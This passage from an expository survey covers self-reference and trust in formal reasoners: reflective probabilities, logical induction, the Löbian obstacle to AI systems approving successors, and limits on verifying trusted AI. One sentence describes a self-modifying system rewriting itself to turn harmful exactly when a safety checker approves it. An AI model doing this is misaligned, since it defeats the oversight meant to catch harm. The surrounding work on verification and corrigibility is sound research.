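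These results are about axioms, and the rule makes the reasoner certain of every axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the first principle, about being certain of one's certainties, might still be true of a reasoner. As with the knower, the problem arises when the reasoner is also certain of the principle.

Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of their system can prove that everything it proves has credence 1. Such a proof would be only a weak kind of self-certification, since it would not claim that what the system proves is true. But the system proves that 0 = 1 has credence 0. If it also proved that every provable sentence has credence 1, it would follow that 0 = 1 is not provable, and the system would have proved its own consistency.

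They left open a still weaker claim, that a sentence has credence 1 on the supposition that it is provable, as long as that supposition has positive credence. A system that proved this would have to be certain of its own consistency. It would have to give credence 0 to there being a proof of 0 = 1, because 0 = 1 has credence 0 on any supposition with positive credence. This certainty would not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the system would not have proved that no such proof exists.

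### Describing oneself to any precision short of exactness

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a form of self-knowledge that a coherent reasoner can have about every sentence, including C. Let P be the reasoner's credences, and let its language contain a symbol for P. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, they require that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

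A reasoner with credence 0.7 in rain is then certain that its credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not be certain that its credence is exactly 0.7.

Credence ½ in C now causes no contradiction. The reasoner is certain that its credence in C is within a millionth of ½, or any smaller margin, but it has only credence ½ that its credence in C is below ½, which is what C states. The principle must be limited to strict inequalities. If it also applied to "at least" and "at most", a reasoner with credence ½ in C would be certain that its credence was at least ½, and so certain that C was false.

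To show that such a P exists, Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a suitable operation leaves some point unchanged. For any coherent credences P, we can list all the true statements of the form "P(φ) is between a and b", then collect every coherent set of credences that assigns probability 1 to everything on the list. We need a P that is itself in this collection.

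Shizuo Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some credences are certain of their own list if three conditions hold for any credences P. First, some credences must be certain of everything on P's list. Some are, because everything on the list is true of P. Second, a mixture of two such sets of credences must also be certain of the list. It is, because a mixture of two certainties is a certainty. Third, credences that get closer and closer to P must eventually satisfy each statement on P's list. They do, because a number strictly between a and b stays between them when it moves a little. A number equal to a could drop below it with the slightest change, so the proof also needs the strict inequalities.

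The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley where the work began at a workshop, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. MIRI also described it as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. That seems too strong, because Tarski's theorem still holds and P may give high credence to false sentences. The result does show that one notion can apply to every sentence of its own language and satisfy something close to Tarski's requirement, if it may take values between 0 and 1.

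This has several drawbacks. The reasoner obeys the principle but cannot be certain of both the principle and its own coherence. If it were, it could reason that a credence below ½ in C would make it certain of C, which is impossible, so its credence in C must be at least ½. It would then be certain that C is false, even though its credence in C has to be ½.

The reasoner's beliefs about its own credence in C also resemble the theory T, which proves that some number encodes a contradiction but also proves, for each particular number, that it does not. The reasoner has credence ½ that its credence in C is below ½. If its credence in C is below ½, the gap must be larger than 1/n for some n. But for every particular n, the reasoner is certain that the gap is not larger than 1/n.

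Finally, the fixed-point theorem shows only that P exists. No program can compute P, or any other coherent credences that give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. If a program could, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one and keep either the sentence or its negation, always choosing one that is reasonably probable given those already kept. This would mechanically produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

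### Credences that can only be approached

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted credences that cover a language rich enough for science and that a learning machine could use. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examined how far these aims conflict. The answer depends largely on the Gaifman condition, an attractive rule that requires the credence that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that at least one of the first n numbers has it.

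This rule is too strong for arithmetic. Peano arithmetic settles every simple check on a particular number, so coherent credences must be 1 for the checks that hold and 0 for those that fail. By the rule, the credence that some number passes a given check must then be 1 if one does and 0 if none does. The same reasoning applies at every higher level of complexity, so every true sentence of arithmetic gets credence 1 and every false one gets 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can even define such credences.

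Without the rule, the credences can be simpler. Mercier and colleagues go through all sentences in order, adding each to the axioms unless the sentences already accepted refute it. This gives every sentence a credence of 1 or 0, but a weighted average of several such assignments gives intermediate credences that can change with evidence. These credences are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that settles on the right value, but its output never shows how close the latest guess is. Mercier and colleagues also show that no all-or-nothing assignment of this kind is easier to compute.

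Mercier and colleagues think that credences of this kind are useless to finite reasoners because the guesses might fluctuate for any length of time. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how quickly their estimates improve.

If a reasoner can only approach its final credences, it matters how good its guesses are along the way. Logical induction is a theory about the quality of those guesses.

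### Credences as market prices

The reasoners considered so far never had to wait for the result of a calculation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) considered a reasoner with limited computing power that thinks a little longer each day. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such a reasoner to be uncertain about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit needs a weaker standard than coherence.

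This standard comes from a market in which each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence on a given day is the price at which it will both buy and sell that sentence's share. Every day, a theorem prover publishes more theorems of some theory, such as Peano arithmetic.

A trader is a program that takes the market's prices as input and outputs orders to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. We assign true or false to sentences in every way that simple logic allows given the theorems published so far, and value the trader's holdings under each assignment. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while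 its possible losses stay within some limit.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that meets this criterion. The two rain tickets that cost $1.20 and return $1 were an example of exploiting incoherence. The criterion excludes only exploitation that an efficient program could find and keep profiting from. If φ and "not φ" repeatedly cost only 90 cents together, a trader can buy both and gain 10 cents each time without understanding φ. A reasoner that hasn't calculated a digit of π is safe from exploitation as long as no efficient trader can predict such digits better than it does.

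Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to compute such prices. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders, gives each one a budget and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those later in the list. Every day it looks for prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Any set of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of everything this trader would buy and lowering the price of everything it would sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot profit.

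The algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so no more than $1 over all days. If any small trader exploited the market, the large one would too, so no small trader does.

Many good properties follow from this criterion. The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. The prices also become coherent in the limit. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

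A logical inductor also learns to believe provable sentences before they are proved. If an efficient program writes out a series of provable sentences, the probability that the inductor gives the nth one on day n approaches 1, even if its proof won't appear for a very long time. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G.H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

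### The price of a paradox

For a market, C becomes a series of sentences, one for each day. The sentence for day n is "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents." The threshold can be any p strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p as n grows.

They explain this with an example in which a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that it will be, your credence rises above 80%, which gives you reason to expect that it won't be. But if you become confident that it won't be, your credence falls below 80%, and you have reason to expect it to stay there. As ten o'clock approaches, your credence should settle so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will measure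 it as above or below.

Traders have the same effect on the market. They buy the sentence when it seems underpriced and sell when it seems overpriced, until the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. To such a trader, the price looks 80% likely to fall below 80 cents. The amount a trader buys or sells has to vary continuously with the price, because an abrupt rule such as "buy below 80 cents and sell otherwise" could leave no price at which trading balances.

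A logical inductor's knowledge of its own prices is therefore approximate, like that of Christiano's reasoner. If a price on day n is between two bounds by a large enough margin, the market becomes nearly certain that it is between them, and the required margin shrinks over time. This result holds for efficiently listed series of sentences, but it may fail for a single sentence on a single day, because the inductor may not yet have learned how its prices work.

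### Trusting that one's theory is consistent

A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic assigns a credence to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction of n symbols or fewer. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor's credence in this claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true if the length limit is any computable function of n, however quickly that function grows.

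This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem. Each of these claims is provable, since one could in principle check every proof of that length. Because these theorems can be listed efficiently, the inductor learns to expect them long before anyone could finish the search.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive on its own, since a reasoner could do as well by assuming every theory is consistent until it sees a contradiction. But given an efficiently listed series of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor also becomes nearly certain by day n that the nth theory is inconsistent, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then. It can also learn this kind of finite trust in theories stronger than its own, so an inductor based on Peano arithmetic can come to trust set theory in the same way, if set theory is consistent.

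The reasoner's credence that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of any length stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit. Suppose the price of "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" kept falling towards 0. A trader could buy one share once it cost less than 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, all these shares might still pay, and the possible gain would grow without limit. Buying shares in consistency in the same way prevents the credence in consistency from falling to 0.

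This is another failure of the Gaifman condition, because the inductor becomes certain of each finite claim but not of the general claim that covers them all. Mercier and colleagues' argument shows that this is unavoidable, since coherent credences that met the condition would not be definable in arithmetic. But the result barely constrains the credence in the general claim, which could be 0.99 or 0.01.

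### Trusting one's later credences

Löb's theorem prevents a reasoner from proving in general that its later proofs will be right, but a logical inductor can have a credence about how good its later credences will be.

One result is that the reasoner's present credence in a sentence comes to equal the average credence it expects to have later. So it does not have a credence of 0.4 today while expecting to raise it to 0.6 tomorrow. This is not enough for trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner with credence ½ in φ that expects to have credence 0 later if φ is true and credence 1 if φ is false. The average credence it expects is ½, the same as its present credence, yet it expects its later self to be as wrong as possible.

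The self-trust theorem excludes this. Roughly, it is that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p,

where the inequality becomes more and more nearly exact as the days pass. If the inductor supposes that it will later have credence above 0.95 in φ, its present credence in φ on that supposition is at least about 0.95, even if it now thinks φ unlikely. This has the same form as Dorst's Trust, with the reasoner's later credence in place of the ideal one. It is also a graded version of "if P is provable, then P", in which high credence replaces proof.

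The formula cannot hold exactly as written. Let φ be the sentence "My later credence in this sentence will be below 0.8." If the inductor supposes that its later credence in φ will be above 0.8, it should now give φ a credence of 0, because φ is false on that supposition, but the formula requires at least 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues call this sharp version of the principle "false and undesirable". It is undesirable because a reasoner that knows exactly what its later self will think of a paradoxical sentence knows something the later self can't take into account, and it should use that knowledge.

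The actual theorem therefore blurs the threshold. It gives each possible later credence a weight w, which is 0 up to p and 1 from slightly above p, and which rises steadily in between. The inequality compares two expected values:

E_now(φ × w) ≥ p × E_now(w), approximately,

where φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If w could only be 0 or 1, dividing both sides by E_now(w) would give the sharp version. With the blur, later credences just below 0.8 and just above it get almost the same weight, so the weight doesn't reveal whether φ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues put it this way for a threshold of ½. Supposing that its later credence is exactly ½, the inductor gives the paradoxical sentence a very low credence, but supposing that it is extremely close to ½, the inductor gives it about ½.

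The blur can narrow every day, so it matters little for ordinary sentences. A mathematician who plans to rely on tomorrow's conclusions rarely cares about sentences about her own credence in them.

### How much the guarantees are worth

All these results describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so its prices could be absurd for the first million days. Nor can anyone calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and give a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price was too low after the given day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an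 unprovable sentence converges to less than $1. But no program can decide provability in such a theory.

So Mercier and colleagues' complaint about credences that can only be approached also has some force here. A logical inductor does better than a series of arbitrary guesses, because its prices have to follow every efficiently recognisable pattern, often well before the proofs arrive. But a reasoner that consults the inductor on a particular day has no guarantee that the inductor has already learned the relevant pattern, including the pattern that makes its own later credences worth trusting.

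The algorithm is also too slow to use. It has to simulate a growing number of traders and search for suitable prices by brute force, and it cannot direct its computation to a question that someone needs answered. Its authors call it a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of uncertainty about logic. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but has helped people think about methods that computers can use.

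The theorem prover's output determines which bets pay, a limit that faster computers would not remove. Suppose a logical inductor starts from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A trader who bets that Peano arithmetic is consistent is right, but she loses her money as soon as the theorem prover outputs the axiom. The inductor's credence in the false axiom approaches 1. For any given number of symbols, its credence that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic is that short also approaches 1, so it is right about everything that anyone could check. It trusts its later credences just as much as an inductor with true axioms does.

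## Whether a reasoner can trust a successor or a machine that reasons as it does

A reasoner that hands a problem to another reasoner has to decide whether to rely on the other's conclusions before seeing them. In a 2013 draft for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued that an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor with a weaker proof system than its own, but not one with an equally strong system, even one that reasons exactly as it does. They called this the Löbian obstacle.

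They had in mind an AI system that builds a better version of itself, which then builds a better version still. They said a design "tiles" if it approves successors of the same design, the way tiles repeat a pattern across a floor.

### Approving a successor

Suppose an agent has unlimited computing power and has to keep a reactor from overheating. It reasons in a formal system that contains Peano arithmetic and some facts about the reactor, and it takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It now considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. To approve this, it would have to reason as follows:

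1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. So if the successor takes action b, "b is safe" is provable.
3. If "b is safe" is provable, then b is safe.
4. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first two lines by studying the successor's design. The third has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it only for actions that it can already prove safe. It could check the successor's actions one by one, but then it would be doing the successor's work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ruled this out with the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent must be able to trust a successor because of general facts about it, without predicting what it will do.

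The third line is provable if the successor's system is weak enough. Peano arithmetic can prove that whatever follows from its first thousand axioms, or its first million, is true, so an agent that uses all the axioms can approve a successor that uses only those. But that successor can only approve others with fewer axioms than it has, so the chain of successors ends after finitely many steps. Starting from one of the infinite stages of Turing's progressions doesn't help, because any descending series of ordinals is finite. For example, an agent at the first infinite stage has to give its successor one of the finite stages, which has only finitely many stages below it.

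### What the partial remedies cost

One idea is to relax the rule and let the agent take only acceptable actions, where an action is acceptable if it is safe or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable. This rule permits every action, though it seems cautious because a chain of proofs about proofs ought to end in a proof of safety. By definition, any provably acceptable action is acceptable. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that every action is acceptable, including switching off the cooling. Henkin's sentence is provable for the same reason.

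Another idea is an endless chain of systems U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, where each trusts the next but not itself. The simple version is inconsistent. The systems differ only in their numbering, so U₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in U₁ by raising each system's number by one. If U₀ trusts U₁, it therefore also trusts itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain by adding a condition. System number n trusts the next one only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and each system can verify it for any particular n. But none can prove that it always holds, so U₀ can no longer convert its proofs. The chain of trust never ends, and no system in it is weaker than Peano arithmetic. However, U₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition always held. It therefore proves that the condition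 fails somewhere, and so that set theory is inconsistent. Like the theory T, which includes the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, U₀ proves a false statement that no calculation will ever refute. An agent that cares above all about truth should not want to base its trust in successors on this construction.

The third remedy, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol k that stands for a whole number. As long as k is above 0, the agent may infer from a proof of a claim that the claim is true with k − 1 in place of k. For example, if its successor proves that an action will be safe for k steps, the agent can conclude that it will be safe for k − 1 steps. The axioms remain consistent whichever number we choose for k, so from outside we can see that the guarantee covers as many steps as we like. But the agent doesn't know which number k stands for, and it has to express its goals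 in numbers of steps.

The LessWrong post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes a stronger version that uses infinite ordinals. An agent can then have the goal of doing something eventually, and wait a while before it has to set a deadline. Other goals remain hard to express because of a problem related to the procrastination paradox. In that paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day. If it can prove every morning that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it can leave the button for the next day. Each successor does the same, and nobody ever presses the button.

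### Whether the obstacle is real

Some people deny that there is an obstacle. They argue that any agent that uses a logic already acts as if its theorems were true, just as people use arithmetic without a proof that it is sound. On this view, soundness concerns how the sentences of a logic relate to the world, so a belief in soundness belongs outside the logic. They conclude that an agent with this belief can accept any valid proof, whether the proof comes from the agent or its successor.

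The objection is that we can write down everything this agent relies on. Let L be its logic and L′ be L plus the belief that L is sound. If L is sound, the extra belief is harmless, and it lets the agent trust a successor that relies only on L. But the agent itself relies on L′, so to trust a successor like itself, it would also need to believe that L′ is sound. It cannot solve this by adopting a single belief that L plus that same belief is sound, because a system with that axiom would prove its own consistency.

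Defenders of the first view answer that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it acts only on valid proofs in L. This is right for an assistant that only has to find proofs, such as a machine with more time than the agent, but not for a successor that has to build a successor of its own. That successor would need a proof in L that acting on proofs in L is safe, which Löb's theorem rules out. Moving the belief outside the logic therefore gains the agent one more step.

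Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started from a system that demands a proof of safety with every proposed change to itself. They argued that this rule rejects even the most ordinary improvement, a faster version of the system that follows the same rule. Their argument answers a more practical criticism, that the rule should be good enough because engineers prove facts about programs all the time. On that view, the system would reject some safe changes that have no proof, which seems tolerable as long as ordinary improvements are not among them.

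People can avoid this by installing the proof checker as a fixed part that the system never has to approve or replace. Mathematicians rely on a fixed checker when they use software to check proofs written by AI systems. With a fixed checker, the system's logic can never improve, and people, rather than the system, have to trust the checker.

### Programs that cooperate because of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also help programs trust each other. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can't be exploited, but it will defect against a program that differs from it by a single comma. A more flexible program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, cooperates if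 it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

Two of these flexible programs cooperate when they meet, even though what each does depends on what the other does. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. This argument proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and they cooperate. Ruth's belief that she would pass her exam worked in the same way.

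Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length. Löb's original theorem doesn't cover them, because a proof that a short proof exists may itself be too long. Critch (2016) proved a version for proofs of limited length, which shows that such programs can cooperate if their limits are high enough. He stressed that this cooperation is robust because it doesn't depend on how the other program is written.

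The programs can rely on a proof of cooperation because finding the proof makes them cooperate, but a successor's proof that an action is safe does nothing to make the action safe. Trust that depends on Löb's theorem can also be fragile. One example is an endless series of agents that reason in Peano arithmetic. Each can stop and receive 0, explode and receive −10, or continue and receive a small gain plus whatever the next agent receives. Each goes through a list of actions paired with payoffs and takes the first action it can prove will bring at least its listed payoff.

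If every list starts with "continue" and a modest payoff, an argument like the one above proves that all the agents continue. But suppose the next agent's list starts with "explode" and a payoff better than −10. That agent would explode only if arithmetic proved a falsehood. The present agent can't rule this out, because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it stops, even though the next agent would never have exploded.

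### Trust as having no wish to change the other

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took up this point in *Understanding Trust* and studied agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance to make certain modifications. The two may be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI system. An AI system trusts people in this sense if it would let them shut it down without trying to influence them.

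Reasoning well is not enough to earn this kind of trust, as a well-known puzzle shows. Someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if you would have paid him after heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, so under the usual theories of rational choice you should refuse. An agent that follows one of these theories would therefore want, before the toss, to change its later self into one that pays, because it doesn't trust that self's choice even though that self will know how the coin landed.

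Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10. In the second version of the theory, the agent chooses a policy that specifies an action for every observation it might make.

Demski and colleagues first prove that an agent of this second kind never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair. A world is fair if the expected value of a policy depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Without this assumption, an agent could lose value just for leaving itself unmodified. In a fair world, any policy that includes a self-modification has the same expected value as the policy of behaving from the start as the modified agent would. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent works out all its actions in a single calculation,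 so it never has to trust a decision that it hasn't made yet.

In the first version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, which can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its credence that its other choice is red is above ⅔, red has the higher expected value, even though pressing green twice would earn more. This agent would gain by turning itself into one that chooses whole policies.

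The second theorem excludes such traps with a coordination assumption. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each action in that policy must also seem to the agent at least as good as the action it would actually take. Given this assumption and fairness, an agent that chooses one action at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the coordination assumption already includes the trust that the theorem was supposed to explain. Demski and colleagues complain that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

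Their third theorem comes closer to what they wanted. The agent knows only that its later choice will be the best one by its own rule, not which one it will be. Each self-modification can fix only one other action. The proof still assumes that the agent values its unknown later choice at least as highly as the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

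*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers the case where this assumption is only approximately true. The error in the conclusion is then no larger than the error in the assumption. For example, an agent that undervalues its later choice by at most one dollar will never prefer a self-modification by more than one dollar. This preference would disappear only if the agent learned to reduce the error to zero for every later decision that a modification could affect.

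A logical inductor seems a natural candidate for such learning, since it comes to trust its later credences. But its first credences can be almost anything, and an updateless agent acts on its first credences, so it needs some way to benefit from what it works out later. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, after you see some practice tosses. If the predictor asks only what you would do after seeing those tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if your credence in heads is below 10/11. If he averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw. So an updateless agent can use evidence when that helps it, but nobody has yet shown how to extend this to what an agent learns by thinking longer.

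Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that an agent is content with its later self by its own estimates, and an agent with absurd credences could be equally content. Lewis's immodest methods had the same weakness, since each recommended itself whether or not it was accurate. On this definition, a person's trust in an AI system also depends on how good her own beliefs about the system are.

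### A program that a trusted system cannot judge

People who trust a machine can sometimes prove things that the machine cannot state. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three properties in their title, as they define them. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it replies "don't know". A group of people trust it if they all assume, for whatever reason, that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

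Their main example is the problem of deciding whether a computer program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Suppose an AI system A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program, here called R, that does the following:

- It runs A on the code of R.
- If A's answer is "well-behaved", it loops forever.
- Otherwise it stops.

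If A answered "well-behaved", R would loop forever and the answer would be false. So if A is accurate, it never gives this answer. But then R stops, so R is well-behaved. People who assume that A is accurate can follow this argument and conclude that R is well-behaved, but an accurate A can only answer "don't know". People can then solve a problem that A can't, so A does not reason at human level.

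The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. Here the program receives another program and a record of A running on it. The program acts only if each step in the record is one A could take and the record ends with the answer "well-behaved". If A had any chance of giving this answer about the program itself, a record of such a run would exist, and feeding that record to the program would lead to a contradiction.

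A similar argument works with time limits. Suppose a program asks A whether the program will run for more than T steps, and stops only if A answers yes. If A answered yes with a few steps to spare, the program would stop within T steps and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore can't settle the question in much less than T steps. People who assume that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time, even if T is a trillion. Panigrahy and Sharan use this to show that A can also need a very long time to determine that no path connects two points in a large network, even when people have a short proof.

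They also replace accuracy with a form of calibration for systems that answer at random. If a system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's actual chance of stopping must be within 0.25 of p, and the same applies to "does not halt". Every system that meets this condition and always finishes will always answer "don't know" about some program that stops with probability at least 0.99. The condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it applies to each program separately. A forecaster can be badly wrong about a program designed to contradict her and still be calibrated over all her forecasts.

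The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on the definitions. Without any assumption about A, people can prove only that if A is accurate, R is well-behaved, and a machine could prove that too. To conclude that R is well-behaved, people assume that A is accurate, and Panigrahy and Sharan say this trust may rest on incomplete evidence or a mistaken theory. If A is not accurate and answers "well-behaved", R will loop forever, and the people who trusted A will have "proved" a falsehood.

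The system also fails only because the problem is about its own answer. Suppose Ann, who never gives a false answer, is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?" She can't truthfully answer yes or no. Anyone who trusts her can work out that she won't answer no, so everyone but Ann can correctly answer no. This doesn't mean Ann reasons worse than other people. But a system that fails a single problem of this kind is not human-level by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, and a person could fail the same test.

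Panigrahy and Sharan defend the definition with an analogy to chess. If a supposedly human-level system struggled with positions that most players can easily solve, it would be missing some part of human thinking. But a better chess engine might not have this weakness. Training a new system to judge R correctly, by contrast, doesn't help for long, because one can then write a new R for that system, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out. They also accept that their result concerns the worst case, and that a system with these limits could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

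### Whether people can do better than every machine

J.R. Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989 used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can match a human mathematician, because the mathematician can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that their aim is different from that of Lucas and Penrose. Lucas and Penrose need the mathematician to know that the machine is consistent, for every machine that might match her. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem has the explicit condition that people assume the system is accurate, so it applies only to systems that people trust.

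The standard reply to Lucas and Penrose is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either. If the machine proves exactly what the mathematician can, she would have to prove her own reasoning consistent in order to prove that the machine is consistent. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out if her reasoning is consistent and Gödel's theorems apply to it. If she instead claims to know without proof that her reasoning is sound, she faces the knower paradox, which shows that an ideal reasoner contradicts itself if it knows in general that whatever it knows is true.

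She could also fail to recognise the machine as her equal, because its program might be too long and complicated for her to tell whether it was consistent.

### Checking every system and checking one

Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Henry Rice later extended this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Panigrahy and Sharan extend their theorem to the same properties, including whether a program ever enters certain harmful states. This version covers only systems that always finish and whose operation doesn't give the program the property in question.

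No checker can always decide correctly whether a self-modifying system will remain harmless. Such a system could run the checker on its own code and rewrite itself into something harmful exactly when the checker approved it.

This limit applies only to a checker that has to reach a verdict on every possible system, so a particular harmless system may still be possible to verify. A program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to check, and engineers can prove facts about much larger programs if they design them to be checked. A checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid all mistakes. A developer who uses only systems that pass will reject some harmless ones, but she can often redesign a rejected system so that a proof is possible. The proof would still cover only the harms she had defined, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that safety goals can be difficult to state formally.

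Redesigning an agent doesn't easily remove the Löbian obstacle. An agent that acts only on proofs in its own system can't, in general, approve an equal successor, however clearly its designers write the code. A designer who trusts the system's axioms can approve the successor herself, but she then relies on a belief that neither the agent nor its successor can prove.

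## When truth-seeking reasoners must come to agree

Two people who want only the truth and respect each other's reasoning can have different credences in the same claim because they have seen different evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if they started from the same credences, their credences in the claim must be equal once these are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

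A prior is the set of credences a reasoner has before it receives any evidence. Reasoners have a common prior if they all start from the same probability distribution and then receive different evidence. A fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If Ann and Bob watch a glass fall and see each other watching, it is common knowledge that the glass fell. If instead each finds the pieces while alone, both know that it fell, but neither knows that the other knows.

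Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. The two people may have quite different evidence, and neither has to know what the other's is. The theorem is about ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power.

### An exchange of opinions

Suppose there are nine equally likely states of the world, and a claim is true only in states 3 and 4. Ann can tell from her evidence which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the actual state. Bob can tell from his which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. They both know all this about each other. The actual state is 1. The claim is true in one of Ann's three remaining states and two of Bob's four, so her credence is 1/3 and his is 1/2. They now take turns announcing their credences.

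| Announcement | States it rules out | States left for anyone listening |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | 1, 2, 3 |

Ann's first announcement rules out 7, 8 and 9, because her credence would be 0 in those states. Bob's announcement rules out 5 and 6, because his credence would be 0 there. If the state were 4, Ann would have started with {4, 5, 6}, and Bob's announcement would have left her with only 4, so she would now be certain of the claim. When she repeats 1/3 instead, Bob can rule out 4, and he agrees with her.

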